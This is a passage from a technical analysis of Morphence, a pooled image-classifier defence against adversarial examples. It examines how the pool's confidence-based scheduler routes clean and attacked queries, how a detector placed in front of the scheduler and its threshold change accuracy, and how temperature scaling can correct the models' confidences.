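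The accuracy result doesn't carry over to ImageNet. With perturbations bounded by 4/255, an undefended ResNet-50 classified 11.48% of Squares images correctly, while three defended versions classified between 42.26% and 56.58% correctly. Grabinski and colleagues had only a handful of ImageNet models, so we shouldn't assume either result is general.

The effect of one-step attacks is less certain. FGSM can't correct its direction after its single step, so it should usually reach a lower loss than PGD, and often less confidence in the wrong class. But if the network were perfectly linear within the box, one step would be the best possible attack. Grabinski and colleagues describe FGSM but don't measure its effect on confidence, so the claim that it fools the scheduler less often is an inference from how the attack works.

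Query-based attacks pass through low confidence on the way to a result. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, studied attackers who see only the returned label. These attackers blend an image of the original class with one from another class and search for the point where the label changes. In one example, the probabilities moved as follows:

| Stage of the search | Cat | Bird |
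|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.977 | 0.002 |
| Step 5 | 0.690 | 0.201 |
| Step 8 | 0.571 | 0.311 |
| Step 15 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| Image from the other class | 0.004 | 0.966 |

At the boundary the two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. Zimmer and colleagues state this limit for the whole search, but it holds only at the boundary, since the probability at step 5 is 0.690. They used the effect as a defence, adding random noise or other image transformations only when confidence was below a threshold. Against PopSkipJump, a strong attack of this type, the method improved accuracy by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2%.

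That argument applies to a single classifier, and it can fail for a pool that uses the most-confident rule, because the pool's label can also change where one member becomes more confident than another. If a defended member answers "cat" at 0.80 and an undefended member's confidence in "dog" rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the pool's answer changes without its confidence dropping below 0.80. An attacker could find that boundary without passing through a low-confidence region.

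### Defended members can be misled too

Defended models' low confidence under PGD doesn't guarantee low confidence under other attacks. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from random noise and changed it, with no limit on the size of the change, until a network assigned it to a chosen class. Both undefended and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% confidence on images that looked like nothing in particular, though this attack is much less constrained than one limited to 8/255.

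Other attacks target confidence directly. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) attacked predictive entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that held up under standard attacks. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) altered images so that the model still gave the right label but with very little confidence, 2.3% in one example. An attacker who could do this to the defended models in an ensemble wouldn't need to fool them, because an undefended model would need only modest confidence in a wrong label to be selected.

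## How is routing precision measured, and how far did it fall under attack?

An overconfident undefended model harms a pool only when the scheduler picks it. Amich and colleagues logged which members of the original Morphence answered clean and adversarial queries. On CIFAR-10, the scheduler sent 91% of clean queries to undefended members, as its designers intended, but it sent only 42% of FGSM queries and almost no PGD queries to defended members.

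### Two shares, and why they are recalls

Routing precision is the share of queries of one kind that reach the group of members meant for that kind. A mixed pool has two of these shares:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{clean queries sent to undefended members}}{\text{all clean queries}}, \qquad R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\text{adversarial queries sent to defended members}}{\text{all adversarial queries}}.$$

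$R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ need to be read together, because a scheduler that sends everything to the undefended members has a perfect $R_{\text{clean}}$ and an $R_{\text{adv}}$ of zero. Any scheduler that ignores its input sends the same share of clean and adversarial inputs to the defended members, so its two routing precisions add up to 1. A scheduler distinguishes clean from adversarial inputs only if the sum is above 1.

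Amich and colleagues call these shares precision, but the usual term in detection is recall, because both formulas above divide by the number of queries of a known kind. Recall is the share of all attacks that a detector catches, whereas precision is the share of its catches that are attacks.

The true precision of the defended group is the share of its incoming queries that are adversarial. If a fraction $\pi$ of all traffic is adversarial, this is

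$$\frac{\pi R_{\text{adv}}}{\pi R_{\text{adv}} + (1-\pi)(1-R_{\text{clean}})}.$$

Suppose 10,000 queries arrive, 1% of them are adversarial, and the scheduler routes them at the rates measured for clean and FGSM images:

| | To undefended members | To defended members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,009 | 891 | 9,900 |
| Adversarial | 58 | 42 | 100 |

At a 1% attack rate, only 42 of the 933 queries that reach the defended members are attacks, or about 4.5%. A defender can't treat a query's arrival at a defended member as an alarm at that rate, because about 21 alarms would be false for every real one. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial queries, the same scheduler would have a true precision of 82%.

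### From routing to accuracy

Every query goes to exactly one group, so a pool's accuracy on one kind of query is a sum over the groups:

$$A = \sum_g s_g\, a_g .$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of those queries that the scheduler sends to group $g$, and $a_g$ is the group's accuracy on the queries it receives. Each product $s_g a_g$ is the fraction of all those queries that go to group $g$ and get the right label.

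Take some invented accuracies and combine them with the routing shares above. On clean images, the undefended members are right 84% of the time and the defended ones 75%. On attacked images, the defended members are right 50% of the time and the undefended ones 2%. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}} = 0.91 \times 0.84 + 0.09 \times 0.75 \approx 0.83,$$

$$A_{\text{adv}} = 0.42 \times 0.50 + 0.58 \times 0.02 \approx 0.22.$$

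If each group's accuracy stayed the same, perfect routing would give 84% accuracy on clean queries and 50% on attacked queries. The scheduler's mistakes lower accuracy by less than one point on clean queries and by 28 points on attacked ones. If 1% of traffic is adversarial, overall accuracy is 82.6%, which looks fine even though the pool gets more than three quarters of attacked queries wrong, so clean accuracy and accuracy under attack need separate figures.

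The formula can also be used to compare the two kinds of routing mistake. In the invented pool, gaining one point of $R_{\text{adv}}$ adds 0.48 points of accuracy on attacked queries, and losing one point of $R_{\text{clean}}$ removes 0.09 points on clean ones. At a 1% attack rate, a defender who loses one point of $R_{\text{clean}}$ must gain about 19 points of $R_{\text{adv}}$ to keep overall accuracy unchanged. At a 10% attack rate, 1.7 points are enough. This assumes that all errors are equally bad, but a defender might reasonably care more about an error that an attacker chose.

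The decomposition fits the published clean accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, the base model is 83.63% accurate and its adversarially trained version is 75.37% accurate. With 91% of queries going to undefended members, the decomposition gives an expected pool accuracy of 82.9%, close to the 82.65% measured with nine defended members.

The weighted average fits less well with eight defended members. That pool scored 84.64%, which is higher than any weighted average of 83.63% and 75.37%. The mismatch probably arises because $a_g$ depends on which queries a group receives and which of its members answers them. The pool has two undefended members, and on clean images the more confident of the two is probably right more often than either alone.

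### Separating bad routing from bad models

A low accuracy under attack could mean that the scheduler picked the wrong member or that every member was wrong. Oracle accuracy helps to separate these cases. It is the accuracy of an imaginary scheduler that knows the true label and picks a correct member whenever there is one:

$$O = \Pr[\text{at least one member is right}].$$

No rule that returns one member's answer can beat the oracle, and neither can a majority vote. *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) proves the claim about voting. If a vote returns the true label, at least one member must have voted for it, so the oracle is right too. But if two of three members make the same mistake, the vote is wrong, while the oracle can still pick the third.

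The published proof contains a small mistake. Cui and colleagues define the best member as the one with the lowest loss, meaning the one that gives the true class the highest probability. With two classes, that member is right whenever any member is, but with three or more it may be wrong when others are right. Suppose one member gives the true class 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45, while two others give the true class 0.36 and each wrong class 0.32. The first member has the lowest loss but answers wrongly, while the other two answer correctly and would win a vote. The proof works if the oracle picks by correctness instead of loss.

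With oracle accuracy defined this way, the error rate splits into two parts:

$$1 - A = \underbrace{(1 - O)}_{\text{no member is right}} + \underbrace{(O - A)}_{\text{a member is right, but the scheduler picks another}} .$$

Suppose the oracle accuracy of the invented pool is 60% on attacked queries. The pool gets 22% right, so 40 percentage points of its error come from the models and 38 from the scheduler. Sending every attacked query to the defended group would recover 28 of those 38 points. The other 10 come from queries that the chosen defended member gets wrong but another member gets right.

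The split by correctness doesn't exactly match routing precision. A scheduler can send an attacked query to an undefended member that the attack didn't fool, which lowers $R_{\text{adv}}$ but does no harm. It can also send the query to the defended group but pick the one defended member that is wrong.

Oracle accuracy is an upper bound on a scheduler's accuracy, and a loose one for large pools. Ten members guessing independently among ten classes would have an oracle accuracy of 65%, since the chance that all ten miss is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. No real scheduler could come close to 65%, because the members' outputs would carry no information about which guess was right.

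### On CIFAR-10, one member took nearly all the PGD queries

Amich and colleagues don't state how many members were defended when they logged the routing. They tested the original scheduler on CIFAR-10 with both eight and nine defended members out of ten, but its successor only with nine. The example commands Amich and Eshete published with their code also use nine. The log therefore probably comes from pools with nine defended members and one undefended member.

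The one undefended member answered 91% of the clean queries, as the designers intended, and the nine defended members answered the rest. But the undefended member also answered almost every PGD query. Choosing members at random would have sent 90% of those queries to defended members.

If a scheduler ignored the image, its routing precisions on clean and attacked images would add up to 1 on average. For FGSM, the sum is 1.33, so the scheduler distinguished clean from attacked images to some extent. For PGD, the sum is probably below 1, which would make the scheduler worse than one that ignored the image. This is the case if fewer than 9% of PGD queries reached the defended members, since a PGD image was then less likely than a clean one to get a defended member's answer.

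The accuracy figures for the original scheduler on CIFAR-10 are:

| Attack | Undefended base model | One adversarially trained model | Morphence, 8 of 10 defended | Morphence, 9 of 10 defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63% | 75.37% | 84.64% | 82.65% |
| FGSM | 19.98% | 36.62% | 36.44% | 38.78% |
| PGD | 10.13% | 14.47% | 10.14% | 10.28% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.25% | 1.34% | 44.50% | 40.91% |
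| SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 60.85% | 62.83% |

Under PGD, a pool in which nine of the ten members were defended was no more accurate than the undefended base model. The two differed by 0.15 points, or about eight images out of 5,000. A single adversarially trained model did better, at 14.47%. All of these figures are poor, since always giving the same label would score about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

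Bad routing caused much of the error, because the defended members could classify many of the queries correctly. When Amich and colleagues later used a detector to send every PGD and FGSM query to the defended members, accuracy was 52.04% under PGD and 46.82% under FGSM. The published code can run both schedulers on the same pools. If Amich and colleagues ran them that way, the oracle accuracy under PGD was at least 52%, and bad routing accounts for at least 42 percentage points of the original scheduler's error.

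Bad routing cost much less under FGSM, only about 8 points, even though more than half of the FGSM queries went to the wrong group. The decomposition suggests why. If the defended members were right on 46.82% of the FGSM queries they received, the undefended member must have been right on about 33% of its own:

$$\frac{38.78 - 0.42 \times 46.82}{0.58} \approx 33.$$

Many of the FGSM images routed to the undefended member therefore hadn't fooled it. Under PGD, it received nearly every image and was right only about 10% of the time. So the damage depends on both the routing precision and how often the undefended member is wrong when selected.

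Amich and Eshete used PGD to train the defended members but didn't test against it in their original evaluation. The scheduler's worst result appeared only when Amich and colleagues retested it for the later paper. They still write there that both versions of Morphence are more robust than adversarial training under every attack on both datasets. The PGD row contradicts this for the original version, and a few lines later they acknowledge a small decrease under PGD.

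### On MNIST, transfer matters more than routing

The MNIST pools had five defended members and five undefended ones, and they did much better:

| Attack | Undefended base model | One adversarially trained model | Morphence, 5 of 10 defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.72% | 97.17% | 99.04% |
| FGSM | 9.98% | 42.38% | 71.43% |
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.14% | 58.02% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.75% |
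| SPSA | 29.04% | 59.43% | 97.77% |

The scheduler still fell short of perfect routing, and the pool misclassified 42% of PGD images. But Amich and colleagues give several reasons why a pool should do better on MNIST. The models start out more accurate, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy less, and attacks transfer less between members. In pools with no defended members, an SPSA example that fooled one member fooled another 40% of the time on MNIST, compared with 78% on CIFAR-10.

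The Carlini-Wagner result is very weak evidence about routing, even though the rise in accuracy from 0.0% to 97.75% is the rule's greatest apparent success. Amich and Eshete also tested pools of four with no defended members, so there was no defended group to route to. Those pools still classified about 91% of Carlini-Wagner images correctly on MNIST and about 42% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had computed the images on the base model, and many of them didn't work on its altered copies.

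On CIFAR-10, accuracy against Carlini-Wagner examples fell slightly as defended members were added, from 44.50% with eight to 40.91% with nine. If good routing to defended members explained the high accuracy, adding more of them should have helped. FGSM examples transfer much better, and the MNIST pool with no defended members reached only about 18% accuracy against them.

The comparison with the two fixed models was probably also unequal. The attack on each fixed model almost certainly used that model's own weights, while the pool's members were tested on images made for another model. The adversarially trained model scored 0.0% under Carlini-Wagner, so it can't have been tested on images made for the base model, because those images fail on most of the altered MNIST copies.

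Another experiment from the original paper gives a fairer comparison. It used Copycat, an attack that sends queries to a target and trains a substitute model on the labels that come back. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute. Here, every system faced transferred examples:

| Attack computed on a Copycat substitute | Undefended base model | One adversarially trained model | Morphence |
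|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 40.33% | 72.75% | 74.06% |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | 97.04% | 98.63% | 98.82% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 16.95% | 39.26% | 39.75% to 40.81% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 51.36% | 54.72% | 55.03% to 58.12% |

On MNIST, Morphence's lead over adversarial training under the Carlini-Wagner attack shrinks from nearly 98 percentage points to 0.2 when the adversarial examples are transferred from another model. The undefended model scores 97.04% on the transferred examples, so they are a weak attack here, and high accuracy on them is little evidence that a defence works.

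This makes the PGD result on CIFAR-10 look worse for the most-confident rule. The single adversarially trained model was probably tested against PGD computed on its own weights, while the pool was tested against PGD computed on the base model. The pool scored four points lower even though its test was easier.

### How far to trust these numbers

The attacks were not designed to exploit the scheduler. For FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, the attacker had the base model's weights and ignored the other members and how the scheduler chose between them. An attacker who targeted the routing could presumably do at least as well as the 10.28% under PGD, and could also raise the success rate of the attacks that did poorly here.

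SPSA was the only attack in the later evaluation that queried the whole system, including the scheduler. The attack was weak, at least as Amich and colleagues ran it, because even the undefended CIFAR-10 model still had 38.96% accuracy. The pool's 62.83% accuracy under SPSA is therefore weak evidence that the scheduler can resist a determined attacker.

All the attacks used a perturbation bound of 0.3 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, this is nearly ten times the standard 8/255 and can visibly damage a small photograph. The routing shares might be quite different at 8/255, because a smaller perturbation should transfer less well and might raise the undefended member's confidence less. Nobody seems to have recorded the routing at that bound.

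The PGD result also looks odd for such a large bound. An undefended CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 0.0% accuracy at 8/255. PGD with a bound nearly ten times as large should push accuracy close to zero, yet the base model kept 10.13%. The attack may have used too few steps or a badly chosen step size, so the exact PGD figures deserve some caution.

The defended models were weak too. The adversarially trained MNIST model was trained on PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples but classified only 4.14% of PGD images and 0.0% of Carlini-Wagner images correctly, possibly because the training bound of 0.5 is large enough to erase the digits. Beating a model this weak doesn't show an advantage over well-executed adversarial training.

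It isn't clear which way this biases the routing results. Better defended members would probably be right more often on the attacked queries they receive, which would raise accuracy. But if they were no more confident, the router would choose them no more often.

With 5,000 queries, the 42% share of FGSM queries that went to defended members has a sampling margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The small number of pools is a bigger limitation. Each dataset had only five, all built from one base model, and Amich and colleagues don't report how much the routing varied between them. Each pool had only one undefended member, so the CIFAR-10 result may depend heavily on how confident five particular networks were.

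The count of adversarial queries also seems to include altered images that didn't cause a misclassification. The undefended CIFAR-10 model still classified 19.98% of the FGSM images correctly, so about a fifth of the FGSM queries weren't adversarial examples for the model the attacker used to make them. An $R_{\text{adv}}$ computed only on successful attacks could be higher or lower than 42%.

The only independent test of Morphence was in a different field, malware detection. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) applied it to classifiers that label programs as harmless or malicious. On a set of Windows programs, examples transferred from substitute models evaded Morphence only about 1% of the time, but an attacker who kept adding features from harmless programs and querying the system could still evade it.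 Once an example had evaded Morphence, it did so again in all 100 repeated attempts, as one would expect from a scheduler that has no randomness while a pool is in service.

### What a report on routing should contain

Most of the uncertainty above comes from numbers that a defender could record during an ordinary test. A useful report would give:

- the pool size, the number of defended members, and which of these settings each figure uses
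- for clean queries and for each attack separately, how many queries each member answered and how many it got right, which is enough to compute both routing precisions and the whole accuracy decomposition
- the routing precisions that a random choice of member would give, since these depend on how many members are defended
- the share of adversarial queries expected in real traffic, and the resulting true precision of the defended group
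- oracle accuracy, and the accuracy when every query goes to the group meant for it
- the accuracy of the same pool under a majority vote, and of its best single member
- the model on which the attacker computed each attack, the perturbation bound and number of steps, and whether the attacker knew about the scheduler
- whether the adversarial queries include failed attacks
- the number of independently built pools, and how much the results varied between them

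## Can a detector placed before the scheduler correct the routing?

To keep attacked queries away from overconfident undefended members, Amich and colleagues put a gate in front of the scheduler in Morphence-2.0. The gate gives each query $x$ a score $M(x)$ for how unlike the training images it is, and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{group}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{defended members} & \text{if } M(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{undefended members} & \text{if } M(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

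The most-confident rule then picks a member of the chosen group. Once the gate sends an attacked image to the defended group, the undefended members' confidence no longer affects the choice.

If the gate mistakes a clean query for an adversarial one, it does little harm, because the user still gets an answer from a member that is perhaps 8 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects suspicious inputs would instead leave the user with no answer. The gate can also save computing time, because only the chosen group has to run. In a CIFAR-10 pool with nine defended members, a clean query needs the detector and one member instead of all ten.

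### How SSD scores an image

The score comes from an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a model that measures how far an input lies from the training data. Morphence-2.0 uses SSD (self-supervised outlier detection), which Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) designed to work without labels. SSD has three steps.

1. SSD trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, called features. It makes two randomly transformed views of each training image. Training pulls the two views of one image together and pushes different images apart. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are unit-length vectors computed from two views of the same image, the loss for that pair is

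$$-\log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u_j / T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{u_i \cdot u_k / T}},$$

where the sum covers every other view in the batch and $T$ is a constant, usually 0.5. The loss is low when $u_i$ is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

2. SSD sorts the training images' features into $m$ clusters with k-means, a method that repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

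3. For a new image with features $z$, SSD computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each cluster and keeps the smallest:

$$M(x) = \min_m \; (z - \mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1} (z - \mu_m).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the cluster's average and $\Sigma_m$ its covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to how much the training data varies in that direction. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. An image that is 10 units from average on the first feature scores $10^2/100 = 1$, while an image that is 3 units from average on the second scores $3^2/1 = 9$. Euclidean distance would rank them the other way round. The directions with the most variance dominate Euclidean distance, but Sehwag and colleagues found that they were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images.

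Features from the network's last block worked best, but with those features, adding clusters made detection worse. Sehwag and colleagues therefore used a single cluster in their main experiments.

SSD separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.996, and from CIFAR-100 with an AUC of 0.906. In both tests it had to detect different kinds of pictures, but an adversarial image of a cat still shows a cat, so these results may not carry over to adversarial inputs.

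### Why the threshold is a percentile

To set the threshold $\tau$, Amich and colleagues score a set of clean training images that they call tuning data. Setting $\tau$ to the highest of these scores would keep nearly all clean queries with the undefended members, but it could also send most FGSM images to them, because a few clean CIFAR-10 images score as high as most FGSM images or higher. For example, if 999 of 1,000 tuning images score below 60 and one scores 300, $\tau$ would be 300, and an attacked image with a score of 150 would go to the undefended members.

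They instead set the threshold at the $k$-th percentile, the lowest tuning score that exceeds $k$% of the others. In the example, the 90th percentile would be roughly the 901st score from the bottom, and it would stay the same if the strangest image scored 3,000. About 10% of the tuning images score at or above this threshold, so the gate should send about 10% of clean queries to the defended group. At the 95th percentile, it should send about 5%.

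These shares hold only if new clean queries score like the tuning images, and a detector can easily give lower scores to the images it was fitted on. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a distance-based detector's threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean images. The threshold was set on the same images used to fit the detector, and it flagged 77% of new clean images. *SSD* avoids this problem by setting some images aside for calibration before training starts.

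Amich and colleagues wanted a threshold that doesn't depend on the attack, but they looked at FGSM scores when choosing $k$. They found that percentiles from the 85th to the 95th lay between the average clean score and the average FGSM score.

### What the gate changed

The CIFAR-10 columns below are for pools with nine defended members out of ten, and the MNIST columns are for pools with five.

| Attack | MNIST, no gate | MNIST, 95th | MNIST, 90th | CIFAR-10, no gate | CIFAR-10, 95th | CIFAR-10, 90th |
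|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.04% | 99.58% | 99.58% | 82.65% | 83.34% | 79.44% |
| FGSM | 71.43% | 86.48% | 86.48% | 38.78% | 46.82% | 46.82% |
| PGD | 58.02% | 94.08% | 94.08% | 10.28% | 28.19% | 52.04% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.75% | 92.28% | 96.41% | 40.91% | 45.08% | 44.67% |
| SPSA | 97.77% | 98.07% | 98.62% | 62.83% | 70.06% | 75.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the gate sent every FGSM query to the defended members at both thresholds. It sent 44% of PGD queries there at the 95th percentile and 100% at the 90th. The rise in PGD accuracy is about what better routing should produce. If the defended members are right on 52.04% of PGD images and the undefended member on about 10%, then 44% routing precision should give

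$$0.44 \times 52.04 + 0.56 \times 10.13 \approx 28.6,$$

and the measured accuracy is 28.19%. Even with perfect routing, the pool still gets almost half of the PGD queries wrong, and no gate can fix that because the errors come from the defended members themselves.

Clean accuracy at the 90th percentile is lower than expected from the design. Lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th reduces accuracy by 3.9 points, or 195 of 5,000 images. If this diverted only another 5% of clean queries, or 250 images, nearly four in five of them would have to go from a correct answer to a wrong one. More likely, the gate diverted well over 10% of clean queries, since it already diverted 8% instead of 5% at the 95th percentile.

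MNIST has the opposite problem. Amich and colleagues report that 100% of clean queries went to undefended members at both thresholds, although a 90th-percentile threshold should divert about 500 of the 5,000 queries. Either the tuning images scored much higher than the test images or something else differed between the two sets. The percentile does not reliably predict the false-alarm rate on either dataset.

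All the FGSM and PGD queries on MNIST went to defended members, so the routing was perfect for the three kinds of query that Amich and colleagues logged. But a much simpler detector could probably catch these attacks, because shifting pixel values by up to 0.3 turns large areas of a black-and-white digit grey.

The gate lowered accuracy against Carlini-Wagner on MNIST from 97.75% to 92.28% with the threshold at the 95th percentile, and to 96.41% at the 90th. Amich and colleagues write that all adversarial queries on MNIST reached the defended members, but that can't be true of the Carlini-Wagner queries at the higher threshold, because lowering it would then not have changed the accuracy. Carlini-Wagner is designed to make small changes, so many of its images probably scored below $\tau$ and went to the undefended group. The 92.28% accuracy fits this explanation, since pools with no defended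 members scored about 91% on the same attack. Without the gate, a confident defended member could still have answered those queries.

On CIFAR-10, the gate's gain against Carlini-Wagner depends on which ungated pool it is compared with. The gate beats the ungated pool with nine defended members by about 4 points, but the ungated pool with eight had already reached 44.50% and was more accurate on clean images than either gated version.

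### Are adversarial examples really outside the training data?

The gate works only if adversarial examples score as more unusual than clean images. Morphence-2.0 relies on the observation in *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem* (Amich and Eshete, 2022) that most adversarial examples are OOD. It isn't obvious that this should hold for small changes, since an image altered by 8/255 looks the same to a person. But small pixel changes can produce abnormal patterns deep inside a network, as *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) points out, and a detector that works on features could pick those up.

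The Morphence-2.0 results don't answer this question for CIFAR-10 because the attacks used a bound of 0.3. An FGSM attack at that bound can move an image by an $L_2$ distance of $0.3\sqrt{3072} \approx 16.6$, compared with 1.7 at a bound of 8/255. In a small pilot with five people, Borji found that random noise with an $L_2$ size of 16 cut recognition of CIFAR-10 images from 85% to 5%. FGSM changes aren't random, and the defended members still classified nearly half of the FGSM images correctly, so the images hadn't lost all their content. But a detector that flags them may be reacting to heavy visible noise, so its success isn't evidence that it would catch attacks people can't see.

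The PGD scores also cast some doubt on the premise, even at this large bound. 56% of PGD images scored below the 95th-percentile threshold but none scored below the 90th, so more than half fell in a band that held only 5% of the clean tuning images. These images weren't far outside the training data as SSD measures it, and detection rose from 44% to 100% only because the threshold moved slightly. A slightly weaker attack could have scored below both thresholds.

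Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) give the broadest comparison for the standard bound in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They tested 16 detectors that work on top of a trained classifier. SSD wasn't among them, but one used the Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's own features. The attacker targeted only the classifier. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each score missed when its threshold accepted 95% of clean images. PGD and FGSM used a bound of 8/255. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and masked PGD changes a small patch by any amount.

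| Attack | Missed by Mahalanobis | AUC | Missed by confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.8% | 0.84 | 99.3% | 0.44 |
| FGSM | 64.2% | 0.79 | 67.2% | 0.81 |
| DeepFool | 54.0% | 0.80 | 39.8% | 0.87 |
| Masked PGD | 78.3% | 0.70 | 82.8% | 0.75 |

The Mahalanobis distance was far better than confidence at detecting PGD, which supports gating on something other than confidence. But it missed almost half of the PGD images, and confidence did better against DeepFool, which tends to leave the top two classes nearly tied. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC also varied a lot between attacks on the same network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a bound of 4/255, it was 0.9995 for PGD and 0.53 for FGSM, which is close to guessing. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 detectors is ready for real use.

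Newer evidence is more favourable, at least for PGD. Borji tested the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in 2026, with a threshold set on held-out images to flag 5% of clean ones. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 98% of PGD images but only 70% of photographs of house numbers. Confidence flagged none of the PGD images. Borji describes the perturbations as small but gives no bound for this figure, so it may not apply to 8/255. The choice of layer and the strength of the attack could also explain part of the gap between this result and the 52% in the earlier study.

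A gap this large can determine whether a gated pool is more accurate than the defended model alone. In the earlier example of two RobustBench models with one query in ten attacked, the defended model alone gets 89.9% of all queries right. Adding the undefended model and a gate that diverts 5% of clean queries and catches 52% of attacks lowers accuracy to 88.7%. If the gate catches 98% of attacks instead, accuracy rises to 91.8%.

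Other recent tests had mixed results. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors got much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from other datasets when the images were attacked, though the Mahalanobis distance still did comparatively well. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that, on medical scans, the Mahalanobis distance detected typical white-box attacks well but raised more false alarms than the paper's own noise-based method. All of these results would be worse against an attacker who targets the detector as well as the classifier.

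Harmless changes can also look like attacks. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), JPEG compression shifted the outputs of several deepfake detectors the same way an attack did, so those shifts couldn't be used to distinguish compressed images from attacked ones. The risk applies to any gate tuned on clean, uncompressed images, although the signal in that paper wasn't a Mahalanobis distance. If users start uploading heavily compressed photographs, the gate might send most of them to the defended members even with no attack.

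### Setting the threshold for real traffic

A lower threshold catches more attacks and diverts more clean queries, so the best setting depends on what each mistake costs and how common attacks are. Let $D(\tau)$ be the share of clean queries that go to the defended group and $U(\tau)$ the share of attacked queries that go to the undefended group. If these mistakes cost $c_D$ and $c_U$, and a fraction $\pi$ of queries are attacks, the defender should minimise

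$$(1-\pi)\, c_D\, D(\tau) + \pi\, c_U\, U(\tau).$$

For an individual query with score $s$, this means choosing the defended group when

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{attacked})}{p(s \mid \text{clean})} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_D}{\pi\, c_U}.$$

For the CIFAR-10 models, diverting a clean query lowers expected accuracy by roughly 8.3 points, and missing a PGD query lowers it by roughly 42. If 1% of queries are attacks, a query should go to the defended members only if its score is at least about 20 times as common among attacks as among clean images. If 10% are attacks, a ratio of about 1.8 is enough.

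A defender can try several percentiles and compare the measured accuracies. On CIFAR-10, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised accuracy by 23.9 points under PGD and lowered it by 3.9 points on clean images. The lower threshold therefore raises overall accuracy only if PGD attacks make up more than 14% of the traffic. If they make up 1%, a mistake on an attacked query would have to be about 16 times as harmful as one on a clean query to justify the lower threshold. If the lower threshold had diverted only another 5% of clean queries, with the usual loss of accuracy, it would have raised overall accuracy once attacks exceeded 1.7% of traffic. The false-alarm rate is therefore worth measuring on fresh images before a defender relies on a percentile.

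Whether lowering the threshold helps also depends on which attack the defender expects. Lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile gained nothing against FGSM and lost 0.4 points of accuracy against Carlini-Wagner. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, an attacker who could choose among the four tested attacks would choose PGD and reduce the pool's accuracy to 28.2%. At the 90th, the attacker would choose Carlini-Wagner and reduce it to 44.7%. In this worst case, the lower threshold raises accuracy under attack by 16.5 points, and it raises overall accuracy once attacks exceed about 19% of traffic.

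Averages can be a poor guide when a single successful attack does serious harm. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that risk depends on how many inputs a model processes and how many of them are outliers, and proposes using the expected worst case within a limited number of samples. Suppose a gate misses 2% of attacks and the misses are independent. An attacker who submits 100 different adversarial images then has an 87% chance of getting at least one to an undefended member. A defender who can't accept that risk could lower the threshold further, but each reduction sends more clean queries to the defended group, and past some point it makes more sense to drop the undefended members.

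## Can the models' confidences be made trustworthy enough to route or combine by?

A gate limits which models can be selected without changing their confidences. A defender could instead correct the confidences, or combine the models' outputs so that an attacker gains less by raising one model's confidence. Some of these methods only rescale existing models' outputs, while others retrain every model in the pool.

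### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct a network's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label never changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the standard method, which picks the $T$ that makes the correct labels of held-out training images most likely. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes more general versions that multiply the logits by a vector or a matrix, or use a separate temperature for each class. But *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a single temperature was often the most effective correction. It also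 found that networks had become worse calibrated even as they became more accurate.

In a pool, each member would get its own temperature. A confidence of 0.9 would then mean roughly a 90% chance of being right on a clean query, whichever member it came from. This prevents clean queries from being routed to a member just because its logits are unusually large. It also takes very little compute, since a pool of ten needs only ten temperatures.

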